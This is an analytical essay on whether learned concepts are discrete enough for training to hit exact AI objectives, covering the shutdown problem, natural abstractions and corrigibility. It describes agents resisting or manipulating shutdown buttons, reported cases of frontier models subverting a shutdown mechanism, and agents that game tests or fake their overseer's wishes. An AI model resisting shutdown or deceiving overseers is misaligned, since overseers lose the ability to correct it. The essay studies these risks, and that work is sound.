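# Are learned concepts discrete enough for training to hit an objective exactly?

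## Why exact objectives look out of reach, and how concepts might help

AI alignment is the study of how to give artificial systems the objectives their developers intend. Developers of today's most capable systems set these objectives indirectly, by choosing a measure of performance and running an automatic procedure that changes a system's internal numbers until the system scores well. This procedure is approximate, but some designs for safe AI work only if a quantity inside the system takes one exact value. Such a design has a *knife-edge target*, meaning that any error, however small, breaks the design. An approximate procedure therefore seems unsuited to hitting the target.

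One reply is that training need not be perfectly precise to reach an exact objective. A trained system sorts its inputs into learned categories, or *concepts*, such as "tree" or "theft", and uses them to predict or choose. If objectives refer to concepts, and the available concepts are well separated, training that lands near the right concept may end up with exactly that one, much as a slightly misspelled word still picks out a single dictionary entry.

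### How training leaves an error

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. A second function, the loss, measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Gradient descent calculates how fast the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats the process with the new values.

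A network with one parameter θ shows where the errors come from. If the loss is (θ − 3)², the best value of θ is 3. Suppose training starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1. The slope at 0 is −6, so the first step moves θ to 0.6, and each later step covers a fifth of the remaining distance. θ is about 0.035 short of 3 after 20 steps and about 0.00004 short after 50. It keeps getting closer but never reaches 3, and developers stop early anyway, partly to save computing time and partly because long training can fit chance patterns in the data.

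Noise adds a second error. Developers rarely compute the slope from all their data. They use a small random batch at each step, which makes the slope slightly wrong. If the error in the slope has a standard deviation (typical size) of 0.6, θ never settles but keeps moving around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A smaller step size reduces this movement but slows the descent.

Finite data shifts the bottom of the loss away from the true target. Suppose the 3 is an average that the developers estimate from examples with a spread of 1. With 100 examples, the bottom typically lies about 0.1 from the true average, and with 10,000 examples, about 0.01. Further training on the same examples only finds the wrong bottom more precisely. All three errors shrink with effort, but none reaches zero. A mistake in the loss, such as rewarding the wrong behaviour, also puts the bottom in the wrong place,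 but more data of the same kind will not fix it.

### A shutdown button on a knife edge

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has worked out the best-known case in which a small error seems to ruin a safety design. His *shutdown problem* is to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A *trajectory* is the whole course of the agent's operation up to shutdown. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably picks that option when offered both. The agent's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, meaning that the slightest improvement to either option would make the agent prefer it.

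Suppose an agent with complete preferences values a short trajectory and a long trajectory at 10 each. The chance that someone presses its shutdown button is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it guards the button, and 0.9 if it tries to get the button pressed. With exact equality, all three actions are worth 10. If training leaves an error of 0.01, so that the long trajectory is worth 10.01, then leaving the button alone is worth 10.005, guarding it 10.009, and trying to get it pressed 10.001, so the agent guards the button. If the error is −0.01, the values are 9.995, 9.991 and 9.999, so the agent tries to bring about its own shutdown. An agent that reliably takes the best option acts on these tiny differences as surely as on large ones. Thornley proved a general version of this result in *The shutdown problem* (2024), under six conditions on the agent's preferences and planning.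 In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley describes the exact equality that developers want as a knife edge they will rarely achieve.

Manipulating a shutdown button takes resources in practice, so an agent's objective can be slightly off and the agent will still leave the button alone. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and then has a 0.1 chance of making two more before it stops, for an expected total of 1.2. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 0.9 chance of making the two later ones, for an expected total of 1.8, so it resists. It would not resist if it expected to make fewer than 1.25 paperclips by staying on, instead of two. This leaves some tolerance for error, but not much, and a useful agent will usually expect to achieve far more than the equivalent of 1.25 paperclips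 by continuing. Thornley also shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up early on in order to manipulate the button later.

A worse difficulty would remain even if training were perfectly precise. Imagine an agent whose job is to discover facts, with six possible short trajectories (zero to five facts found) and six possible long ones. To be useful, the agent has to prefer more facts to fewer. Thornley shows that if its preferences are also complete and consistent, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. John Wentworth gives the intuition in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. If an agent prefers outcome A2 to outcome A1, it cannot be indifferent both between A1 and B and between A2 and B, because it would then have to be indifferent between A1 and A2. So training could make the agent exactly indifferent between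 the trajectories in one pair, but the agent would still have a preference in most of the others.

Thornley himself proposes dropping completeness. He would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, and to choose at random between trajectories of different lengths. No improvement to the longer trajectory, however large, would then create a preference for it. Wentworth worries that agents of this general type might shift probability back and forth between the button being pressed and not being pressed, in ways that add up to manipulation. Thornley answers that his agents would already disprefer any resistance that requires them to give something up, and that such manoeuvres cannot overturn an existing preference.

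The early tests of this idea also use a target that tolerates small misses. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds and scored their neutrality by how evenly they spread their choices over the available lengths. With two lengths, a 50–50 split scores 1 and a 45–55 split scores about 0.993, so missing the exact value barely lowers the score. Some of the demands for exactness in the precision argument therefore come from a particular design, and a different design can avoid them.

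Thorstad's main objection is that Thornley's theorem doesn't cover the case that matters, when a person has asked the agent to shut down. An agent that cares about human wishes might resist shutdown when no one has asked for it and still comply on request, just as a dog that prefers to eat something disgusting may drop it when told. The objection is reasonable, but it depends on the agent caring about human wishes, which training also has to instil.

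Tests on real models do not settle the matter. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Thorstad adds that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in three leading models, but sensitivity to the wording of a prompt is different from a small error in a trained value.

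### Missing a point and missing a region

The precision argument often comes in geometric form. A set has *measure zero* if it is so thin that a point drawn at random from a continuous space falls in it with probability zero. A single point on a line has measure zero, and so does a line drawn across a square. If θ ends up near 3 with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1, the chance of landing within 0.1 of the target is 68%, within 0.01 about 8%, and within 0.001 about 0.8%. The chance of landing exactly on it is the limit of that sequence, which is zero. (Computers store numbers to finite precision, so the true chance is minute rather than nil, but nobody should build a safety case on the difference.)

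Most engineering works despite imprecision because it accepts a range of results. With the same figures, if any value within 0.3 of the target is acceptable, training succeeds 99.7% of the time. Training is certain to miss a single point, but its chance of missing a region depends on the region's size. Anyone who argues from measure zero therefore has to show that the set of acceptable results has measure zero.

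In the preprint *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) tries to show this for safety in general. Yao claims that the robustly safe parameter settings of a common type of neural network have zero volume. In the proof, each network has a safety margin and counts as safe if the margin is at least some threshold ε. Yao argues that a small change to the parameters can always push the margin below ε. But the proof also assumes that the margin varies continuously with the parameters, which implies the opposite. If a network has a margin of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.2, every sufficiently small change leaves the margin above 0.2, so the network sits inside a solid ball of safe networks. At most, the argument shows that the boundary of the safe set is thin, as it is for ordinary regions like a disc.

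Yao's simulation supports the same conclusion. Of 50,000 randomly drawn policies (rules that map inputs to actions), about 186, or 0.372%, fell below the chosen hazard threshold of 0.01. A random sample from a continuous space would almost surely contain no member of a measure-zero set, so the result shows that such policies are rare rather than impossible, although Yao presents it as support for the theorem.

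Much of the pessimism comes from the definition of safety. Yao counts a system as safe only if it causes no catastrophic harm on *any* possible input. One theorem also assumes that exactly one of the functions the system could compute is safe. Another, which concludes that training paths never meet the safe set, takes it as an axiom that this set is thin. The worst-case standard has some merit because, as Yao says, a capable system with a bad objective would search for the rare inputs on which safeguards fail. But a strict standard usually shrinks the target region without reducing it to a point. Only a requirement of exact equality, like the one in the shutdown example, does that by itself.

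Training might also hit a target of measure zero because its results don't have to follow a smooth distribution, which is what the inference from measure zero to impossibility assumes. If some part of the procedure sends a range of near misses to the same value, that value comes up often, even though it has measure zero in parameter space.

### The reply from concepts

A small circuit shows how a range of parameters can yield one exact result. Suppose a unit takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and switches on when their sum exceeds a threshold t. For any t from 1 up to, but not including, 2, the unit computes the logical function AND. Training that stops at t = 1.37 therefore produces the same function as training that stops at t = 1.62. An imprecise threshold can give exact behaviour here because the unit has only a few possible behaviours.

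The reply from concepts extends this to objectives, in two steps:

1. The candidate concepts are far apart, compared with the error of training.
2. Something in training pulls the objective onto one of them.

One version of step 1 is John Wentworth's claim that the space of natural abstractions (summaries of the world that many different learners would come to use) is approximately discrete. Step 2 gets less attention, but step 1 doesn't help without it. Suppose "human wellbeing" sits at position 0 on some scale and the nearest rival concept sits at 1. If training can leave the objective anywhere on the scale, it might leave it at 0.07, even though no natural concept sits there. The objective would then differ slightly from human wellbeing. To rule this out, either the system must be unable to represent an objective at 0.07, or training must make that objective unstable.

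Regularisation, which adds a penalty for complexity to the loss, might supply the pull, depending on the form of the penalty. Let w be the strength with which an objective depends on some irrelevant concept, and let a be the value of w that the data alone would favour. Minimising (w − a)² + 0.2|w| gives w = 0 exactly whenever a lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so it removes small errors completely. Minimising (w − a)² + 0.2w² gives w = a/1.2, which is closer to zero than a but reaches zero only if a is already zero. If a is 0.06, for example, w is 0.05. Weight decay, the standard penalty in training large networks, is squared. Even with the absolute-value penalty, noisy gradient steps would make w jitter around zero unless the training procedure includes a rule that sets small values to zero.

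A looser candidate is a general bias towards simplicity. Thornley relies on one when he argues that his neutrality condition is easier to instil than full agreement with human preferences because it is simpler. Thorstad's version is about features. He criticises a 2023 model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which treats every reward function that fits the training data as equally likely to be learned. In that model, if a reward function favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the rewards of two states that never came up in training produces an equally likely reward function that favours staying on. Adding more such states can make the odds of shutdown arbitrarily low.

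Thorstad finds the assumption of equal odds implausible, because networks learn features that carry over to new cases. He is probably right that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. But this shows only that training favours some ways of generalising over others. A model could refuse both thefts while having any of a continuous range of slightly different notions of theft. The reply from concepts works only if training narrows that range to one.

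### Concepts on a line

Suppose both steps hold, and training always ends on the concept nearest to where it would otherwise have stopped. Suppose also that the concepts are evenly spaced along a line, with the right one at 0, and that the training error is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Training then ends on a wrong concept when the size of the error exceeds half the distance between neighbouring concepts.

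| Distance between neighbouring concepts | Error that causes a wrong choice | Chance of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 0.5 | about 6 in 10 million |
| 0.6 | more than 0.3 | about 0.3% |
| 0.4 | more than 0.2 | about 5% |
| 0.2 | more than 0.1 | about 32% |
| 0.1 | more than 0.05 | about 62% |

Training has zero chance of hitting the target exactly when the possible values form a continuum and there is no pull, but it is almost certain to hit it when concepts are 1 apart. The outcome depends on *separation*, the distance between a concept and its nearest neighbor relative to the error of training. Even perfectly discrete concepts can be too close together. In the bottom row, where concepts are 0.1 apart, training usually reaches the wrong one.

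Placing concepts on a line makes the reply look stronger than it is, partly because a concept on a line has only two neighbours, while in a space with thousands of dimensions it can have a great many. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, it will make a given neighbour at distance 1 closer than the correct concept about 3 times in 10 million. With a million such neighbours, at least one could be closer up to 29% of the time.

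The example also assumes that the error centres on the right concept. If a flaw in the reward instead shifts the centre by 0.6, with concepts 1 apart, training picks a wrong concept about 84% of the time. Reducing the noise makes this worse, because the outcomes then cluster more tightly around a point that is closer to the neighbouring concept. Discreteness corrects small random errors but not a target that the developers have put in the wrong place, and it can turn a moderate bias into a complete switch to the wrong concept.

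### Selection, extension and weight

"Hitting an objective exactly" can mean three things, and Thornley's own discussion of shutdown supplies an example of each.

*Selection* concerns which concept the objective refers to. Developers who train an agent to avoid resisting shutdown might get an agent that avoids resisting shutdown, one that avoids touching the button, or one that avoids resistance its overseers can see. These are different concepts, and the example on a line is about the choice among them.

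A concept's *extension* is the set of cases that fall under it. Thornley points out that an agent that delays shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting shutdown, while an agent that delays it by satisfying its user is not. Two agents could both have a concept that deserves the name "resisting shutdown" and still disagree about which of these cases belong in its extension. The disagreement might never show in training, but it would show under *distribution shift*, a difference between a system's training inputs and its later ones, if the later inputs include the cases on which the agents disagree.

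*Weight* is how much one concept counts against others in the objective. Suppose the paperclip agent has an aversion to resisting shutdown, measured in paperclips. Resisting gained it 0.6 paperclips in expectation, so any aversion above 0.6 keeps it from resisting, and training doesn't need to hit an exact value. But an aversion that is strong enough for a gain of 0.6 can be too weak for a gain of 600, and the gains grow as the agent becomes more capable. Thornley doubts that developers could be confident of having trained in an aversion "both sufficiently general and sufficiently strong", which are conditions on its extension and its weight respectively.

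The equality between short and long trajectories, where the knife edge first appeared, also depends on how much weight the agent gives each one. An agent could have exactly the right concept of shutdown and still value the long trajectory at 10.01.

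## The arguments for and against a discrete set of concepts

Wentworth made the discreteness claim while defending the wider hypothesis that many kinds of mind will arrive at the same abstractions because the structure of the world makes them useful. A reader had objected that human concepts depend on human history and instincts as well as on the things they describe. Wentworth agreed that minds differ in which abstractions they use. People on a tropical island, for instance, may never form a concept of snow. But he denied that two people could have intuitive concepts of snow that were different yet arbitrarily close together. If he is right, pointing roughly at a natural abstraction is enough to pick out exactly one.

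The claim allows some variation between people. A skier can have several concepts of snow where a city dweller has one, provided that each finer concept is distinct from the others. Verbal definitions can also differ slightly, because Wentworth doesn't think people store concepts as definitions. People can also refer to an abstraction too large for a brain to hold. Biologists, for example, can discuss the statistical pattern in the DNA of trees and estimate parts of it. This would help developers, who could point a system at a concept they can't spell out.

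Discrete concepts can still be arbitrarily close together. In the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, every number is separate from its neighbours, but the gaps shrink towards zero. If concepts were spaced like that, some would be closer together than the error of training. The reply from concepts also needs a measure of distance, which Wentworth did not supply. Two notions of theft might agree on 99.9% of cases and still be far apart in a network's parameters, or a tiny change in one parameter might turn one notion into another that disagrees with it about many cases.

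### Learning words from a few examples

Wentworth supports the claim by noting that people learn what others mean by a word from very few examples. A small calculation shows why this is surprising. If objects differed in only 20 yes-or-no properties, there would be about a million kinds of object, and a word could in principle mean any collection of those kinds. A learner who considered every collection would have to be told whether the word applies to each of the million kinds, because knowing the answer for some would not help with the rest. A learner who considers only 1,000 candidate meanings needs about ten well-chosen examples, since each can rule out half of the remaining candidates. Real objects have far more than 20 properties, so people must be ignoring almost all the possible meanings.

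Even if children consider only some of the possible meanings of a word, those meanings may not be discrete. Suppose a child knows that "tall" starts somewhere between 170 and 190 centimetres, and asks an adult about one height at a time. If the cut-off is one of 20 whole numbers, five well-chosen questions will find it. If it can be any number in the range, five questions will narrow it down to a band about 0.6 centimetres wide. The child learns quickly in both cases, and nobody would notice the difference in conversation.

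The argument from quick learning shows that people bring strong expectations to word learning, but these can favour a narrow continuous range of meanings as easily as a list of separate ones. Only more examples can distinguish the two possibilities, because they would eliminate the learner's error if the meanings are separate but only shrink it if the meanings form a continuous range. Evidence for discreteness would have to show that experienced speakers end up with the same concept, even in how it applies to awkward cases, which quick learning doesn't show.

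The expectations might also come from human brains and not from the world. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's work, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner count quick word learning as some evidence for natural abstractions, at least among humans, but caution that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about minds in general. People who learn the word "justice" quickly from each other may be relying on instincts that an AI system lacks.

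### Speed, temperature and everything in between

Chan and colleagues separate the claim that concepts are discrete from the claim that most minds draw on the same small stock of information. In their example of a rotating gear, different observers might track its speed, its temperature or both, while none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom. These observers could all draw on the same stock of information without sharing a discrete set of concepts. If ω is the speed and T the temperature, an observer could track aω + bT for any numbers a and b, and each choice of a and b gives a slightly different concept.

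Even a small influence from another variable can matter. Suppose a control system's concept of speed is ω + 0.01T, where ω is the gear's speed in turns per second and T is its temperature in degrees. At 10 turns per second and 50 degrees, the system measures 10.5 and tries to maintain that value. If the gear heats up to 90 degrees, the system keeps its measure of speed constant by slowing the gear to 9.6 turns per second. Tests at a constant temperature would not reveal the fault.

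Wentworth's mathematical account of abstraction doesn't by itself exclude these mixtures. It starts from information that an observer can recover from many separate parts of a system. An observer can recover the speed and the temperature from any patch of the gear, and therefore every mixture of the two. Chan and colleagues add that no theorem available in 2023 showed any discreteness, so the claim rested on examples and intuition.

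Usefulness gives a better reason to expect the pure concepts. Speed predicts how fast the next gear will turn, and temperature predicts whether the gear will burn a hand. An observer with only one mixture can predict neither accurately. An observer with two different mixtures can work out both, but has to unmix them first, so a learner under pressure to save effort should prefer speed and temperature. But the pressure weakens as a mixture gets purer. If the temperature typically varies by 10 degrees, an observer who uses ω + 0.01T as the speed is off by about 0.1, for a squared error of 0.01. With ω + 0.001T, the squared error is only 0.0001. Accurate prediction therefore favours the pure concept over every mixture, but only slightly over a nearly pure one, much as a squared penalty shrinks a weight without ever making it zero.

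Chan and colleagues don't expect abstractions to be perfectly discrete. They think slightly different abstractions will suit different systems, depending on the systems' values and surroundings, and claim only that this ambiguity is too small for neighbouring abstractions to blend into each other. On this reading, each natural abstraction is a small cluster of nearly identical concepts, and training could reliably reach the right cluster without reaching a particular concept inside it. That would be enough for a design that tolerates small errors, but not for one where an error of 0.01 is already harmful.

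### A precedent in the philosophy of language

Philosophers have raised a version of this problem about ordinary language. Saul Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. This person's answers fit the hypothesis that "plus" means addition, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that it means a function that matches addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 for everything else. David Lewis argued in the 1980s that usage alone cannot settle what words mean, and that some candidate meanings are more natural than others. In his view, a word refers to the candidate that best combines fit with usage and naturalness, so "plus" means addition because addition is far more natural than the other function.

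Lewis's view resembles the reply from concepts, with usage in place of training data and naturalness settling what usage leaves open, but it has trouble with everyday words. Lewis tied a property's naturalness to how simply it could be defined in terms of fundamental physics. A definition of "tree" in those terms would be extremely long, and so would a definition that counted one more kind of large shrub as a tree. If the two are almost equally unnatural, naturalness can't determine which one "tree" means. Wentworth's standard, usefulness for prediction, handles such words better because it doesn't require a definition in terms of particles. It also counts more concepts as natural. Chan and colleagues think that cars are probably as natural an abstraction as trees, whereas philosophers dispute whether artefacts can be natural kinds.

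A theory of meaning is also less useful to developers than to philosophers. Lewis explains why an interpreter may take a speaker to mean addition. But if a network has learned to return 5 for large numbers, it will return 5 whatever anyone says its symbols mean. To get addition, developers need a training process that favours it, and they can't get one from a fact about reference.

### Too many similar concepts

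The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner accepts that natural abstractions exist but thinks there may be too many. If there are only a few, developers can point in roughly the right direction and let regularisation move the system to the nearest one. If there are many, or the target is complicated, there will be a natural abstraction almost wherever developers point, and regularisation won't reliably move the system towards the one people care about. For human values, the candidates might include what people choose, what they say they want, what they would want if they knew more, and many versions of each.

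Crowding would also make values less stable. Steiner compares two ways a person's values can change. Heroin creates a new desire quite unlike the person's old ones. A political belief can instead drift with the surrounding culture, in steps so small that the person never feels any conflict. An AI system whose possible goals lie close together could drift in the second way during further training. If the goals were widely spaced, a change would require a jump, which the developers would be more likely to notice.

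*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. A concept is more natural if more of the efficient learning algorithms favour it and it has a simpler place in efficient descriptions of the world. AI systems should then use the most natural concept in each cluster, however many similar ones it contains. For human values, the post suggests that this concept is a minimal summary of the values people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. A commenter objected that this seems to concede the point, because the values people want are then not the ones a system would naturally learn. The post's author answered that the minimal summary captures what the various models of human values have in common and would be safe to optimise, but gave no argument for its safety and said they were not confident in the position as a whole.

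The commenter's objection is a good one, because a bias towards natural concepts can move a system away from the intended concept as well as towards it. Suppose training picks the concept with the lowest sum of error on the data and a penalty for each bit of complexity. The intended concept has two alternatives, a simpler one and a more complicated one that fits the data slightly better because it also fits some of the noise.

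| Concept | Misfit | Complexity | Total at 0.1 per bit | Total at 0.03 per bit | Total at 0.01 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended concept | 0.10 | 12 bits | 1.30 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Simpler rival | 0.20 | 10 bits | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Complicated variant | 0.05 | 15 bits | 1.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The simpler rival wins if the penalty is above about 0.05 per bit, the complicated variant wins if it is below about 0.017, and the intended concept wins in between. Developers could set a penalty within that range. But each additional rival can narrow the range, and with enough rivals there may be no penalty that selects the intended concept. Steiner's objection therefore doesn't depend on concepts forming a continuum, because a long enough list of separate concepts can cause the same problem.

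### Concepts that depend on who is looking

An objection about the difference between "tree" and "justice" first prompted Wentworth's claim. Trees exist whether or not anyone thinks about them, so a mind can learn most of the concept by studying trees. Justice may have a natural core, since any group of agents has to deal with cheating and cooperation. But the human concept probably also reflects social instincts, which evolved through a long series of accidents. If those accidents could have gone slightly differently in countless ways, there could be countless slightly different concepts of justice.

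The reader who raised the objection also suggested a partial answer, and Wentworth agreed with it. A concept can become natural once sufficiently influential agents use it. For example, an AI system that predicts courts, voters or customers has to model what they think is just. This is plausible, but the system would then learn a concept of what particular people consider just, and those people disagree. Wentworth has put the chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but he is less certain that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because values vary so much between cultures.

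The same reader raised a subtler difficulty about concepts too large for a mind to hold. If someone compresses a photograph without losing any information, their goals don't affect what they keep, but if they have to discard some of it, what they discard depends on their goals. A forester and a painter with limited memories might therefore keep different summaries of the same wood, and a small change in either person's interests might change their summary slightly. Wentworth replied that people can refer to a summary without holding it in full, as they do with tree DNA. That works when the full summary is a single definite thing, but it doesn't help when a mind has to act on the shortened version, which its goals have shaped.

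*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that a system's concepts also depend on its senses, the pressures on its memory and computing power, and its goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue, even if it is otherwise identical to a system with a colour camera. In the essay's thought experiment about goals, an agent can move a cursor around a board of 6 × 6 pixels and flip the colour of the pixel beneath it. One agent earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. A second, otherwise identical agent earns points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the 4 × 4 square in the middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably form concepts of top and bottom, and the second concepts of rim and centre. The essay concludes that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike.

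Wentworth replied in the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural* that the hypothesis needs a shared environment but not shared senses or goals. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He accepted that it would count against him if capable systems with different goals and general enough tasks failed to converge. He thinks weak or narrow systems may use different subsets of the natural abstractions, but he expects every subset to come from the same "specific, discrete set" rather than from a continuum.

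This reply deals with most of the examples, because systems can use different concepts that are all discrete. If one system has the concept "blue" and another lacks it, that doesn't show that a concept exists partway between having "blue" and lacking it. The pixel game is harder to answer. A change to its scoring rule could move the boundary between top and bottom by one pixel, and the agent's concept would move with it. On a board of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, that would change the top region by only 0.2%. Wentworth could fairly answer that the board has no structure of its own, whereas trees share so much in their DNA, shape and chemistry that a slightly different boundary would lead to worse predictions. That answer works well for trees, but it is less convincing for concepts whose boundaries depend on what people want, as the boundaries of justice at least partly do.

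As a compromise, Alex Altair suggested that small changes in a system's goals may produce only small changes in its concepts, and that only a very contrived goal would produce very different ones. This would be reassuring for designs that tolerate some error, but it would also mean that concepts shift smoothly as goals shift, which contradicts the claim that they are discrete.

Physics gives another reason to doubt that there is one set of concepts for every observer. Wentworth uses the example of a gas, whose energy, volume and number of particles contain nearly all the information that a human or a superintelligence could use to predict its later behaviour. But physicists have to choose how finely to describe the gas when they derive the laws of heat from the motion of molecules, and an observer who could follow single molecules might choose differently. Chan and colleagues note that relevance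 also depends on distance, since a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not in another galaxy. They ask whether levels of description are clearly separate or shade into one another. Agreement among today's networks isn't enough to show that every observer would share the same concepts, because most of them learn from photographs, text and code that people produced at a human scale.

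If concepts depend on scale, that is evidence against their being universal more than against their being discrete. Classical and quantum mechanics describe the world in very different terms, and concepts often change abruptly in the limits that connect such theories. Two observers at different scales could each have a discrete set of concepts, even if the two sets were completely different. An AI system that works among people at their own scale might share their concepts, but it would have less reason to once it worked mainly with molecules or markets.

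### Right concepts, continuous weights

Even if all of these objections fail and training reliably finds the right concepts, an objective still has to weigh them against each other. Suppose the fact-finding agent from the shutdown example values each fact at 1 and subtracts a penalty p for a long trajectory. To be indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with five, it needs p to be exactly 2. If p is 1.99, it prefers the long trajectory. The network could represent "fact" and "trajectory length" perfectly and still get p slightly wrong, because p is a continuous quantity that training adjusts in small steps.

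A weight of zero is a partial exception, because an objective that doesn't refer to a concept gives it a weight of exactly zero. Discreteness might therefore help developers who want a system to ignore something completely. It doesn't help with shutdown, because an agent that gives no weight to shutdown itself can still find more facts by running for longer, so it has a reason to stay on.

Developers might try to avoid exchange rates by ranking the concepts. The agent would first minimise its interference with the shutdown button and consider facts only to break ties, so no number of facts could outweigh any interference. But real options rarely tie exactly. If the agent estimates that one plan has a 0.1000 chance of affecting the button and another has a 0.1001 chance, it takes the first plan even if the second would find a thousand more facts. This agent would be safe in one respect but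 close to useless unless the developers added a tolerance, and they would then have to set its size, which is another continuous quantity.

Building the balance into a single concept seems more promising. Paul Christiano, in *Corrigibility* (2017), describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it switch off when someone presses the off button. The agent switches off because the overseer wants it to, not because of "delicately balanced incentives". It may misjudge the many trade-offs in the overseer's preferences, but it can learn what the overseer wants from the overseer's reactions. Developers don't need to set an exact weight for shutdown during training, but they do need an agent whose objective really is the overseer's preferences. The problem therefore becomes one of selection, where discrete concepts could help.

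Incomplete preferences are another way to avoid the need for exact indifference. Suppose an agent gives each option two scores, and prefers one option to another only if it is higher on both. If a short trajectory scores 10 on both, and a long one scores 11 on the first and 9 on the second, the agent has no preference between them. Training errors smaller than 0.5 in each score wouldn't change this. Because a range of scores gives the same result, an imprecise training procedure can produce it.

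In this simple version, the agent lacks a preference only within a limited range of scores. If the long trajectory improves by 2 on both scorings, it scores 13 and 11 and the agent prefers it, and a capable agent may well find improvements of that size. Thornley's proposal avoids this problem by ruling out every preference between trajectories of different lengths. Incomplete preferences remove the need to balance the weights exactly, but the developers still depend on the agent to judge when a trajectory ends as they would. For example, if an agent hands its work to a copy of itself just before it switches off, it is unclear whether its trajectory has ended or continued.

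### Whether an agent would correct a near miss

An agent might help to remove an error that training leaves in its objective, which the arguments so far treat as permanent. Christiano calls an agent corrigible if it helps people to check whether they built the right system, fix their mistakes and stay in control. He argues that an agent that is corrigible enough will tend to become more so, because even if it knows its overseer's preferences only approximately, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Agents that start out slightly wrong in different ways would therefore end up in the same place. Christiano describes this as a broad basin of attraction, and developers would need only to land somewhere inside it rather than hit the target exactly.

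The basin corrects slight errors, as a pull towards the nearest concept would, but the corrections come from the agent and its overseers after training. Christiano similarly concludes from this that developers can treat failures as discrete events and worry less about slight errors. He concedes that some small changes to a mind would still take it out of the basin, so developers have to choose designs for which the likely errors would not do so.

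Most goals have no such basin. Suppose an agent wants something close to human flourishing but not identical to it. It will correct its mistakes about how to achieve its goal, but it has no reason to correct the goal itself, because it would then produce less of what it now wants. Christiano makes the same point about an agent that defers to people only because it shares their long-term values, since a slight divergence in values would make it their adversary. An agent will correct its goal only if that goal refers to people's wishes and leaves them free to revise it, and training still has to select such a goal. An agent that aims at what its overseer *appears* to want would also improve with practice, but it would get better at maintaining that appearance.

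Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), argues that the basin won't help much even if the goal is well chosen. In practice, its pull consists of engineers finding, understanding and fixing problems, with some help from the AI, and they can only fix problems they can see. Gillen compares them to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but have to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builders can quickly find and fix leaks and drag on the lake, but they need a theory of waves, rust and stress to predict whether the hull will survive the storm. He thinks that nobody has a comparable theory for AI systems, and that training against a visible fault may hide the fault without removing its cause.

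To illustrate the effect on the basin with rough numbers, suppose an agent's goal is off by 0.2 and tests can reveal 0.15 of that. If each round of correction removes half of the visible error, ten rounds leave about 0.0001 of it, and the agent passes every test. More rounds won't remove the other 0.05, and the developers may trust the agent with more because of its good test results.

Gillen's examples of hidden faults come from human psychology. A person may not notice a desire until they have the means to satisfy it. Someone who behaves well out of habit may drop the habit after thinking about it carefully. An agent with faults like these couldn't report them in advance, because it would be guessing about its future self just as the engineers are. A commenter asked why there wouldn't be a middle stage in which the agent starts to notice a problem and still wants to report it. Gillen agreed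 this could happen but expected most such changes to be quick. Another commenter replied that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and that people who lose their religious faith often do so in stages. Gillen accepted that the comparison was decent and that overseers might sometimes catch the process in time.

That exchange weakens his conclusion that the iterative approach is "near guaranteed to fail". He reaches it by imagining faults that would pass every test and judging how likely each one is, and he admits that a creative person could imagine too many. He argues more convincingly that a basin corrects only the errors that somebody detects. Christiano explains why a corrigible agent would want to help, but such an agent could still be unaware of its faults.

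There is almost no experimental evidence on either side. Max Harms, who has developed a plan for training AI systems to have corrigibility as their only goal, originally relied on a similar basin. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had followed, such as benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea.

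## What mathematical results show about discreteness

In 2023, Chan and colleagues knew of no theorem showing that concepts are discrete. Wentworth and others have since proved results about when different learners must share concepts. Information theorists had already worked out when a few separate values best describe a continuous quantity.

Some of these results are about the *set* of concepts, for example whether a learner would track temperature at all. Others are about a concept's *values*, which might be every possible temperature or only "hot" and "cold". A concept also has *boundaries*, such as the exact temperature at which "hot" begins. A theorem that settles one of these can leave the others open.

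### Two conditions for a natural latent

Suppose a learner observes several parts of a system, X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ. A *latent* is a variable that the learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: P[X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × … × P[Xₙ | Λ]. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at another.
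- *Redundancy*: H(Λ | Xⱼ) = 0 for every j. Each part alone is enough to work out Λ.

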